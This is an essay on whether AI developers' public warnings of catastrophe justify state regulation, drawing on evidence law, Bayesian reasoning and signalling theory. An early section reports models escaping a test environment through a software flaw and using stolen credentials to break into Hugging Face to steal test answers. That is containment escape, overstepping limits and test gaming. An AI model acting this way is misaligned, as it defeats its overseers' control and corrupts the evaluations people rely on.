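# AI developers' warnings about their own technology as an argument for regulation

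## What AI developers have said, and the argument drawn from it

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence publicly warn that AI could cause a catastrophe, and some of their leaders and researchers say it could cause human extinction. Legislators, campaigners and journalists cite these warnings as a reason for strong state oversight. They argue that if even the developers are afraid, the danger is probably real, and governments should not leave the developers to handle it themselves. Versions of this argument go back to 2023. It became a serious political argument in the United States in September 2026, when one researcher's resignation drew an audience of over 100 million and two members of Congress unveiled a bill to ban the most advanced AI.

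An AI developer is a company that builds advanced AI models, or someone who works at one. Frontier models are those at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. A developer warning is a public statement by an AI developer that AI, including its own, may cause grave harm. Many warnings concern existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Most recent ones concern superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work.

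### Executives

Company leaders began to warn politicians in earnest in May 2023, half a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, though some had worried about AI before they ran AI companies. On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and he asked for government action. Townhall, a conservative news site, reported his testimony along with Senator Dick Durbin's observation that companies very rarely ask lawmakers for regulation.

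Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a one-sentence, 22-word statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The nonprofit's director, Dan Hendrycks, told Roose that the statement was deliberately short so that people who disagreed about the specific risks and the remedies could sign it. The signatures are therefore good evidence that these people took extinction seriously, but not that they supported any particular remedy.

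On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had broken out of a closed test environment, which gave executives an event to cite. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models found an unknown software flaw that got them onto the open internet. They then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Altman, who had until then been a leading advocate of acceleration, afterwards told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to prepare (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

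Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons for slowing the growth of AI's abilities. The first was that AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, which could move too fast for anyone to understand the results. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He conceded that nobody got hurt and the damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents with the same inclinations could take over the entire internet. He proposed that every frontier company admit embedded evaluators (outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access), that companies in democracies coordinate on standards and speed, and that democratic and authoritarian governments seek agreement with each other. Calls for a pause had made little sense to him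 in 2023, when the models were too weak for anyone to learn much about controlling stronger ones. By his account, he changed his mind because of what the systems had since started to do.

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), came out on 30 November and is more measured about the danger than much of the commentary on it. He argues that the probability of disaster depends on what builders and governments choose, rather than being fixed, and that the right choices can make it very small. He calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", but he still wants to slow down and outlines a law to do so.

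Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own memo, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. They call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but also propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the limits would loosen as safety methods improve, and that a company would have to show adequate safeguards before it crossed each threshold. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. But Constantin notes that they do not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance, or what would follow a breach. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, took the memo as a fancy way of saying that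 "there are no limits". That is harsh, since a company that kept its commitment to show safeguards first would be constrained by it. But without a stated limit or anyone to check compliance, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI was keeping that commitment.

### Staff, and people who left

The largest collective warning was *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. They wrote that AI companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then accelerate beyond human understanding or control, and that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing this work. Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026)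 lists Amodei as a signatory, along with Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and the number of signatories later reached 1,386.

The signatories asked for the means to slow down later if necessary, not for a slowdown now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks the letter needed mild wording to get so many signatures and that the compromise was worthwhile. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, thought the letter far too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge was somewhat likely or almost certain to fall, the authorities would close it at once, and the engineers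 would look bad if they opened a joint statement with talk of better commutes.

Mowshowitz also reproduces a rough count that compares signatures with each company's headcount on LinkedIn. By this count, signatories made up 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind, or about 4% overall. These figures don't measure the share of staff who are worried.

Many employees of those companies do no research, and nobody knows how many people saw the letter and declined to sign it. The organisers also seem to have sought out senior signatories. Surveys of researchers are a better way to find out how many share the letter's view.

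On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned with a series of posts on X. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes him as writing that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He denied that this was a marketing stunt and said that senior people who chose sensible phrases for the press expressed fear in private. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate given the competitive pressure on it, though not fake, and objected to private companies deciding on their own whether to develop such systems.

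In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but that he feared what racing would lead it to do. He had worked there for only four months and left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. Most of what he offers is therefore testimony about what his colleagues believe, which bears on whether the warnings are sincere but much less on whether they are correct.

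Colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed him within a day. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, another research lead there, said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". The Next Web rightly cautions that Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate of an unprecedented event, not a company forecast or a measurement, and that many serious researchers give far lower estimates.

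Huamani (2026) reports in *'Gambling with our lives'* that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Others had said nearly the same to far smaller audiences. For comparison, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, cites Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, which drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026, which drew about 1 million. Lichtenberg thinks public anger over data centres had made people more receptive, and points out that a belief can spread because people keep encountering it, whether or not it is true. The size of Coxon's audience explains why senators reacted, but it is not a reason to trust Coxon more than Sharma.

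### Pioneers

AI pioneers are the scientists whose research today's methods are built on, whether or not a company employs them. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's risks, and has put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award (computing's highest prize) for work on neural networks, signed the extinction statement in May 2023. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them and was leading AI research at Meta at the time, had not signed when it came out. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI with human feedback, has also publicly warned of an AI takeover.

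Geoffrey Irving, who worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gives a much higher figure than Hinton. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Averaging these figures would not give a meaningful estimate, because Hubinger's is for extinction within ten years, Irving's has no time limit, and Hinton's is for catastrophe.

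### Danger, control and the state

People who cite the warnings tend to treat three claims as one: that AI may be catastrophic, that its developers cannot control it alone, and that the state should act. These claims are independent, and several speakers hold one without the others.

| Speaker | How bad could it be? | Can developers handle it alone? | What should the state do? |
|---|---|---|---|
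| Signatories of the May 2023 statement | Extinction is a real risk | No view given | No view given |
| Signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* | Progress may outrun human control | No company or country will slow down alone | Help to build tools for pacing |
| Coxon | Extinction, perhaps by 2030 | Competition overwhelms the safety work | No particular law, but companies should not decide alone |
| Hubinger | Over 10% chance of extinction in a decade | Anthropic has no plan yet for superintelligence | No view given |
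| Amodei | Serious, but very small with the right choices | A good example helps; only law binds everyone | Require safeguards and a slower pace, without a pause |
| Altman and Brockman | Humanity could lose control | Cautious companies need shared rules | Limits, with no enforcer named |

In the table, the claim about control has two meanings. Hubinger means that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, which is a technical problem. The staff who signed the July letter mostly mean that a company that slows down alone loses the lead to a less careful one, which is a problem of competition. A law can address the competition problem by stopping companies from undercutting each other on safety. For the technical problem, it can at most give researchers more time to find a method.

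### The argument in six steps

Nobody among its advocates sets the whole argument out in order. Put together from what they do write, it runs like this:

1. The people who build frontier models know the technology better than anyone else.
2. They stand to lose by calling it dangerous.
3. Makers of earlier technologies rarely spoke about their own products this way.
4. So the danger is probably real.
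5. The companies cannot restrain themselves.
6. So the state must restrain them.

The case for step 1 rests mainly on access. Developers work with models that the public has not seen, and Axios concluded in September that for this reason it "seems reckless not to take them seriously". Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed made a similar point to the company's oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that safety staff "see risks before anyone else" but need outside experts to work out what to do about them. This qualification matters because people who see a problem early may not be able to predict where it leads.

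In step 2, the warning becomes what lawyers call a statement against interest, a claim that would normally harm the speaker's own interests and that people often believe more readily for that reason. The potential harm differs greatly between speakers. A chief executive may frighten customers and invite regulation, while an employee may lose a job, shares or the right to speak. In 2024, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained in a public letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. The Hill noted that six of them withheld their names.

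The history in step 3 usually appears as an aside. Examples are Durbin's remark to Altman and Roose's 2023 comment on the "unusual position" of executives who wanted tighter rules for a technology they were racing to build. These asides mix the claim that companies have usually fought regulation with the claim that makers have seldom called their own products dangerous. A firm can do either without the other, and the argument depends on the claim about danger.

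Steps 1 to 3 are meant to work together. If the developers know the technology, they are unlikely to be mistaken, and if warning goes against their interests, they are unlikely to be lying. If such warnings are also rare, they are more than the usual talk about a new product. Without any one of these steps, the conclusion in step 4 is weaker but could still hold, because someone could believe in the danger on other grounds, such as the Hugging Face break-in itself.

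For step 5 the advocates again rely on the developers' word. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, Marks said that colleagues who fear extinction keep working because of "commercial incentives" and a belief that less responsible rivals would otherwise get there first. Experts who spoke to Nolan gave the same reasons why companies want a neutral party to verify a slowdown and hold everyone to it at once. This step depends less than the earlier ones on the developers' honesty, because a sceptic who thinks every executive is lying about extinction can still accept that firms in a race will skimp on precautions.

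Step 6 follows from there only with the further premise, rarely stated in print, that the state can restrain these companies without causing worse harm than it prevents.

### From investigation to prohibition

In the strong version of the argument, the warnings justify a strict law, such as a ban, a licensing system or a compulsory slowdown. In the weak version, they justify investigation through hearings, mandatory disclosure and access for outside inspectors. The weak version is much easier to defend, because even a modest chance of catastrophe is reason enough to investigate, and a government can end an inquiry that finds nothing. Supporters of a strict law must also show that the danger is large enough to justify the loss of benefits, and that the particular law they propose would reduce the danger.

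Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, makes the strong version of the argument. The day after Coxon resigned, Sanders wrote that "the very people building this technology admit" it could threaten humanity's future, and gave this as the reason for legislation to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. He and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled the bill on 23 September. By its sponsors' own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would prohibit any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, halt advanced development until a new federal agency has rules in place, and punish individual violators with up to 20 years in prison. Because it covers systems that only match human performance, the ban is much wider than its title suggests. The bill's supporters also rely on step 5. Common Dreams' *Sanders,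 Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) quotes the objection to letting "a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules".

Some developers support the ban. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, names Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke for himself and called existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course. The executives whose warnings made the news do not go nearly so far. Amodei rejects a pause outright, and Altman and Brockman want to keep building. Sanders can reasonably accept their account of the danger and reject their remedy, but he cannot then claim their authority for the ban and would have to defend it on other grounds.

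Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, takes a middle position. His Fortune opinion piece, *The people building the most powerful AI* (Carson, 2026), starts from the fact that warnings that once came only from outsiders now come from researchers inside the leading companies and from two of their chief executives. He asks Congress for mandatory incident reporting, guaranteed access for independent auditors, and binding standards for risky internal tests. Reporting and access are ways of gathering information, so most of his programme belongs to the weak version of the argument, with legal force added. He has a good practical reason for wanting that force, because the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in worked at OpenAI's discretion, on its timetable and within the scope it allowed.

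Carson puts weight on the "convergence" of the warnings, but it is weaker evidence than it would be if the speakers had spoken independently. Amodei and Altman spoke within days of Coxon, Altman was agreeing with Amodei, and all of them had the same summer's incidents in mind.

*AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), a column of 2 December by Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen of the news site Axios, is the most concise statement of the argument. It reports the statements of 30 November, together with support for human control from Hassabis and for regulation from Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman. It observes that most businesses have fought limits on competition "since the dawn of capitalism", but the AI builders are now begging for them because they trust neither themselves nor each other. The column ends, "Maybe we should believe them," and endorses no particular law. In September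 VandeHei had asked only that Congress drop everything else to understand what the insiders were seeing, which is exactly the weak version of the argument. Axios had also admitted that warnings this vague were "impossible to validate or appraise". That admission is a serious problem for the strong version but almost the whole case for the weak one, since the obvious response to a grave claim that no outsider can check is to give somebody the power to check it.

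### Where the objections strike

Critics most often object that the warnings are strategic, which would undermine step 2, the claim that developers lose by giving them. Warnings may advertise a product's power or lead to regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the regulated firms instead of the public. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, made the charge of regulatory capture against Amodei's November plan, arguing that start-ups, unlike large companies, cannot absorb the fixed costs of compliance. Amodei had written in September that his company had been accused of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture because of its advocacy. People who ask why the companies keep building what they claim to fear are also disputing step 2, because they doubt that the speakers mean what they say.

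Other critics question the developers' judgement rather than their sincerity. Knowing how to build a model may not qualify someone to forecast its effects, and people who join AI companies may already have believed that AI was extraordinarily powerful. The latter would be a selection effect, meaning that the people heard from are not typical of those who could have spoken. Both points count against step 1. Historical examples of inventors or industries warning about their own work would be evidence against step 3.

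Critics also dispute step 4 directly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies but were nothing like a separate, superintelligent species. If they are right, AI developers misunderstand what they are building, however honest they are. Other critics of step 4 accept that AI does harm but deny that extinction is the harm to worry about. In 2023, the sceptics Roose described were more concerned about biased and incorrect answers.

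Some people in government dispute step 5, and Amodei disputes it in part. The White House preferred a voluntary accord, which the companies signed on 29 September. Amodei argues that one company's good practices spread to its rivals because recruits and customers reward them. He now wants a law as well, because he thinks only a law reaches every company.

Even some people who accept all the earlier steps criticize the inference to step 6. Sacks's complaint about compliance costs would apply to a badly designed law no matter how real the danger is. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, signed the July letter. In a comment, he agreed that "the problem statement is real" but said that pacing would work only if countries did it together and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

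## How much a warning against self-interest should change our beliefs

Step 2 of the argument treats developer warnings as statements against interest. In American federal courts, Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a jury hear certain second-hand statements of this kind because they hurt the person who made them. Judges have had to work out how far to trust such statements, and much of their reasoning also applies to AI developers.

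### What a court will accept

Courts normally exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts, because the speaker took no oath and the other side cannot cross-examine them. As amended, Rule 804(b)(3) of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* makes an exception for a statement so contrary to the speaker's interests that a reasonable person in the same position would have made it only if they believed it. The statement might, for instance, cost the speaker money or property, or expose them to a lawsuit or prosecution. A New Jersey Courts report on the state's own rules quotes the federal drafters' assumption that people do not say such things "unless satisfied for good reasons that they are true".

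The exception applies only when the speaker is unavailable to testify, like the witness in the law-journal article *Facially Exculpatory Yet Inherently Incriminating* (2019), who would almost surely have invoked the right not to incriminate himself. When one side offers a confession in a criminal case, other circumstances must corroborate it. Even then, the judge decides only whether the jury may hear the statement, and the jury may disbelieve it. Congress, however, can put AI developers under oath and ask follow-up questions, so legislators who rely on developers' essays and posts are settling for weaker evidence than they could get.

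The Supreme Court narrowed the exception further in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). Police had stopped Reginald Harris's rental car and found 19 kilograms of cocaine in the boot. Harris admitted carrying it but said that it belonged to Fredel Williamson. He refused to testify at Williamson's trial, so a federal agent told the jury what he had said, and the jury convicted Williamson. The Supreme Court set the judgment aside. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that a confession does not make the statements around it more credible, because mixing falsehood with truth is an effective way to lie, especially when the truth hurts the speaker. Harris's first account had mixed the two in this way. He admitted carrying the cocaine but lied about a Cuban supplier, a note and a delivery to a dumpster, none of which did him any harm. He gave up his only real defence by admitting that he knew about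 the cocaine, but he may have named Williamson in the hope of a shorter sentence.

Four of the nine justices would have excluded everything Harris said. Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for them that he had been caught red-handed, so he lost little by admitting his part and gained by making someone else the "big fish".

O'Connor's method is to consider each remark in a statement separately and trust only those that hurt the speaker. Samuel Marks gives two reasons why frightened colleagues keep working at Anthropic. The first is money, and an employee gains nothing by saying that money keeps people in jobs they think may end the world. The second, fear of less responsible rivals, may be equally true, but it excuses the people who stay, so it needs independent support. The same method applies to an essay that warns of catastrophe and then recommends a law that its author's company could easily live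 with.

Ginsburg's point applies to the timing of a warning. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an executive who said that AI might slip out of control was conceding what everyone could already read in the news. The same statement would have been a bigger concession a month earlier.

The rule also has a limit that matters more for AI than in the cocaine case. The drafters' notes, in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2013), list perception, memory and narration as factors in evaluating a witness. Speakers are less likely to lie when a statement goes against their interests, but they are no more likely to have perceived the facts correctly. Harris could see what was in the suitcases. Developers are in his position when they report present facts, such as a model's escape or the lack of a plan for aligning superintelligence. When they forecast extinction,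 they are giving an opinion about something nobody has observed, and the fact that it goes against their interests shows only that they probably believe it.

### The false-alarm rate

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives a way to work out how far a warning should move somebody's beliefs. In its odds form it is one multiplication:

odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

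The likelihood ratio is the chance of a warning if the danger is real, divided by the chance of a warning if it is not.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that AI is gravely dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that developers would warn 80% of the time if the danger were real, but only 5% of the time if it were not, because warnings drive away customers and invite regulators. A warning then has a likelihood ratio of 80 divided by 5, or 16, which raises the odds to 16 to 19 and the probability to about 46%.

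Now suppose that companies benefit from warning, so that a safe industry would warn 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio falls to 80 divided by 60, or about 1.3, and the same warning raises the probability only to about 6.6%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But they show that two people who disagree only about the companies' incentives can reasonably draw very different conclusions from the same warning.

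The false-alarm rate is the chance that an industry would warn of danger even if its technology were safe. In the table, the chance of a warning if the danger is real stays at 80%, while the false-alarm rate and the listener's starting belief vary.

| False-alarm rate | Belief after the warning, starting from 1% | Starting from 5% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 46% | 80% |
| 20% | 4% | 17% | 50% |
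| 60% | 1.3% | 6.6% | 25% |
| 80% | 1% | 5% | 20% |

Most of the dispute over developer warnings is, in effect, about the false-alarm rate. Those who say "maybe we should believe them" think it is low, and those who say "hype" think it is high. The 80% is also a guess, and a truly dangerous industry might well keep quiet. But warnings can be informative even if they are rare, provided that they are much rarer from people with nothing to warn about. If a dangerous industry would warn only 20% of the time and a safe one 1.25% of the time, the likelihood ratio is still 16.

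Developers of a safe technology might warn that it is dangerous because warning benefits them, or because they sincerely but mistakenly fear it. The theory of statements against interest deals only with lies. Perfectly honest developers might, for example, come to fear their technology 90% of the time if it were dangerous and 45% of the time if it were safe. If they were equally ready to voice their fears in either case, their warnings would have a likelihood ratio of just 2, and would raise a 5% belief that the technology is dangerous to less than 10%. Even proof that AI developers are sincere would therefore leave open how well their fears track real danger, which depends on their judgement and on how much of their outlook they share with each other.

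A simple way to test whether people apply this reasoning consistently is to ask how they would have interpreted silence from the industry. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, silence should have lowered the 5% belief to about 1%. People who find the warnings alarming should therefore accept that silence would have reassured them. If they would have taken silence as a sign of a cover-up, they had already made up their minds, regardless of the warnings.

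### What cheap talk can convey

Economists call a message "cheap talk" when sending it has no direct consequences for the speaker and nobody can check it. The standard account is Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, a speaker who knows the facts advises a listener who must act, and the two do not want quite the same thing. Crawford and Sobel proved that some information can still get through, but only in a coarse form, and that more gets through when the two sides' interests are closer.

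Jiang (2025), in *Communication games between managers and market*, works through the simplest case with a manager and shareholders, and it transfers easily to an adviser and a government. Suppose the true danger lies anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and the adviser knows it. The government wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants, so a danger of 0.4 calls for a strictness of 0.4. The adviser wants them stricter by a fixed amount, the bias. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the actual strictness and the strictness it wants, so large gaps matter much more than small ones.

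If the government believed exact figures, the adviser would add the bias to every report. The government would expect that and subtract it, the adviser would add more, and exact figures would become uninformative. But vaguer reports can still be credible. With a bias of 1/12, the adviser can say "low" for any danger below 1/3 and "high" for any danger above it. The government then sets strictness equal to the average danger the word covers, which is 1/6 for "low" and 2/3 for "high". An adviser who sees a danger of exactly 1/3 would like a strictness of 5/12 (1/3 plus 1/12), which is equally far from 1/6 and 2/3, so they have no reason to prefer either word. An adviser who sees less danger does better with "low", and one who sees more does better with "high", so neither gains by lying.

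The dividing line is 1/2 minus twice the bias, so it falls as the bias grows and reaches zero at a bias of 1/4. At that level of bias or higher, the adviser would want to say "high" whatever the facts were, so the government learns nothing.

The government can therefore learn a good deal from cheap talk. In the case with a bias of 1/12, a single word cuts its average squared error by two-thirds, from 1/12 to 1/36. "Low" covers a third of the range and "high" covers the rest, so an adviser who leans towards alarm is more precise when reassuring than when warning. The reverse is true of an adviser who leans towards calm. Jiang describes a related result about stock analysts. When investors cannot tell whether an analyst's incentives match their own, the analyst can credibly give them bad news but not good news.

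For AI, this means that both the size and the direction of a developer's interest in alarm matter. A company that loses by frightening people can warn credibly even if issuing the warning takes no money or effort. A company that wants the public frightened whatever the facts fits a case that Wolitzky (2024) singles out in *Cheap Talk*, in which the speaker always wants the listener to take the same action and so conveys nothing. Wolitzky also shows how such a speaker can still be useful, using the example of a seller with two goods who only wants the buyer to buy something. The buyer can believe the seller about which good is better, because the seller does not care which one sells. In the example, this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and also leaves the buyer better off. Similarly, a developer that always wanted more alarm might be a decent guide to which danger is worse, as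 long as it did not profit from the ranking.

Public warnings are not pure cheap talk, since a false one can damage the speaker's reputation. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models speakers who face a penalty for lying. That penalty turns their words into signals, which economists study separately from cheap talk.

### Costs that a cynic would not pay

A costly signal is an act that would not be worthwhile for someone who did not hold the belief it signals. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, uses the economist Michael Spence's classic 1973 example. An employer can see a job applicant's education but not their ability. If education is easier for able people, they can get so much of it that less able people would not find it worthwhile to match them. The employer can then treat a degree as a sign of ability, even if the degree taught nothing useful.

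A warning is not credible just because it goes against the speaker's interests. An example from *Signalling*, a set of Columbia University lecture slides, can be adapted to show why. A good used car is worth $1,000 and a bad one $800, but buyers cannot tell them apart. Sellers can get a certificate of quality, which costs $50 for a good car and $250 for a bad one. The certificate adds $200 to the price, so only owners of good cars buy it. If it instead cost $150 for any car, every seller would gain $50 by buying one, and buyers would learn nothing from it, even though each seller had paid three times what the owner of a good car paid before.

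Developer warnings can fail in the same way. Suppose every company that warns about AI loses some customers but more than makes up for the loss by looking responsible. Every company would then warn, whatever it believed. A developer's losses from warning are therefore not enough to show that the warning is sincere. One also has to explain why a developer who did not believe the warning would not have given it.

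Some acts against self-interest are evidence of sincerity because sincere people have more reason to do them. An employee who resigns in protest gives up the same salary whether they are sincere or not, but a sincere one gains a clear conscience and perhaps a slightly safer world, which a cynic does not value. The resignation is weaker evidence if it also brings other rewards, such as fame or a better job elsewhere. Most developer warnings are statements rather than sacrifices, so we have to look at the companies' conduct to see whether they have made sacrifices to match.

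### Advice that nobody expected

The argument that "even the developers are afraid" is persuasive mostly because developers have an interest in playing down the risks of their own technology. In a 1985 paper on how a rational decision-maker should use imperfect advice, the political scientist Calvert found that it can make sense to seek out biased sources. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies Calvert's model to foreign policy and argues that when an adviser recommends against their own known leaning, leaders learn about a policy's risks in a way they could not from a neutral adviser.

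Suppose a minister asks two people whether to build a dam. One is neutral and gives the right advice 80% of the time, whether the dam is good or bad. The other loves dams and approves 95% of good ones and 60% of bad ones. If the neutral adviser says no, the odds that the dam is bad rise fourfold, because they reject 80% of bad dams and 20% of good ones. If the dam-lover says no, the odds rise eightfold, because they reject 40% of bad dams and only 5% of good ones. The dam-lover's approval, however, is only weak evidence that a dam is good.

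Real figures from medicine support the same conclusion. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the research sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of the research sponsored by drug companies. Goldman uses this to show that interests distort expert opinion. It is also a reason to pay close attention when a company's own study condemns its drug, although the 5% does not measure how often company-sponsored research condemns a good drug, because it covers bad drugs too.

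How much a warning should change our beliefs depends on which way the adviser leans. People who assume that AI companies lean towards optimism will find a warning surprising and give it a lot of weight. But if the companies in fact lean towards alarm, a warning is what we should expect from them, and reassurance would be more surprising. The leaning may also differ between speakers. Altman's talk of pacing in the summer of 2026 seemed surprising because he had been a leading advocate of acceleration, whereas a warning from Amodei would have surprised few people.

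But Altman had expressed this fear years earlier. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute quote him as writing in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He co-founded OpenAI that same year. A listener who knew this should have been less surprised in 2026 and should have changed their beliefs less.

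An adviser's better information makes up for bias only to a point. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult an adviser with similar aims but less information, one with better information but more bias, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may at first drop the like-minded one, because this helps keep the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader gives up on the informed adviser too. Legislators face much the same choice between AI companies and outside academics. Embedded evaluators would give them a better option, because they could know nearly as much as the companies without owning shares in them.

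### A thousand signatures

Additional warnings can strengthen the case when the people giving them reached their views independently. Suppose that one developer's warning has the likelihood ratio of 16 from the earlier example, and that a second developer then gives the same warning. If the second developer reached their view independently, the ratios multiply to 256, and a 5% starting belief rises to 93%. If the second merely repeats the first, the belief stays at 46%, its level after the first warning.

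Goldman proves the general point with Bayes' rule. Once we know what the first expert thinks, the second expert's agreement adds evidence only if they are more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. He calls a person who fails this test a "non-discriminating reflector". Even someone who shares the first expert's opinion only 40% of the time fails it if they share that opinion just as often when it is false as when it is true. Most real cases lie between this and full independence. If the second developer would agree 90% of the time when the danger is real and 60% of the time when it is not, their agreement multiplies the odds by 1.5 and raises our belief in the danger from 46% to 56%.

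Counting signatures without this correction gives absurd results. Suppose that each of the 1,134 original signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* were independent and very weak evidence of danger, with a likelihood ratio of 1.1. Together they would multiply the odds of danger by about 10 to the power of 47. That would make a person certain of almost anything, and nobody thinks a petition justifies that much confidence.

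Goldman describes two ways a second expert's agreement can add real weight to the first's view. The second expert can reach the same view by a separate route, such as a different experiment, or can check the first expert's reasons for missed flaws and find none. In AI, an outside team that catches a model deceiving its testers has its own evidence, and so does a researcher who tried to refute a colleague's argument and failed. People who have read the same internal reports, worked on the same models and argued on the same forums add much less to each other's warnings, however sincere they are. A few warnings from people with different evidence could therefore outweigh a long list of signatures from one workplace.

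Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's principle about dependent opinions, arguing that it is not true in general and that the formal proof needs an illegitimate assumption. A follower's agreement can be evidence, because people choose whom to follow, and the choice of someone who is good at recognising sound reasoning is some evidence that the leader is right. A machine-learning engineer who could have worked anywhere, and who came to share a safety researcher's fears after years of hearing objections to them, is not just repeating the researcher's opinion. But a defence of this kind works by showing that the follower would have been less likely to agree if the leader had been wrong, and Goldman already counts agreement of that sort. It gives us a reason to ask how each signatory came to their view, but not to go back to counting signatories.

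In theory, rival companies could keep each other honest. Wolitzky describes a set-up in which two advisers both know the truth and the listener responds to any disagreement with a choice that both advisers hate. Neither adviser then gains by lying alone, so honest reports are stable. Wolitzky does not claim that this set-up is realistic, and AI companies may not know the truth. If no company knows how dangerous superintelligence would be, rivals may agree only because they are making the same guess.

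### Motive and fact

Yudkowsky and Soares think that attention to the speakers is mostly a distraction. On the page that quotes Altman, they argue that whether chief executives can raise money by talking about danger tells us a little about how far to trust them, but not much about the danger. Whether a warning is profitable does not determine whether it is true. People who want to know whether superintelligence would be dangerous should ask, for example, whether anyone can build an AI that would stay friendly after surpassing human intelligence.

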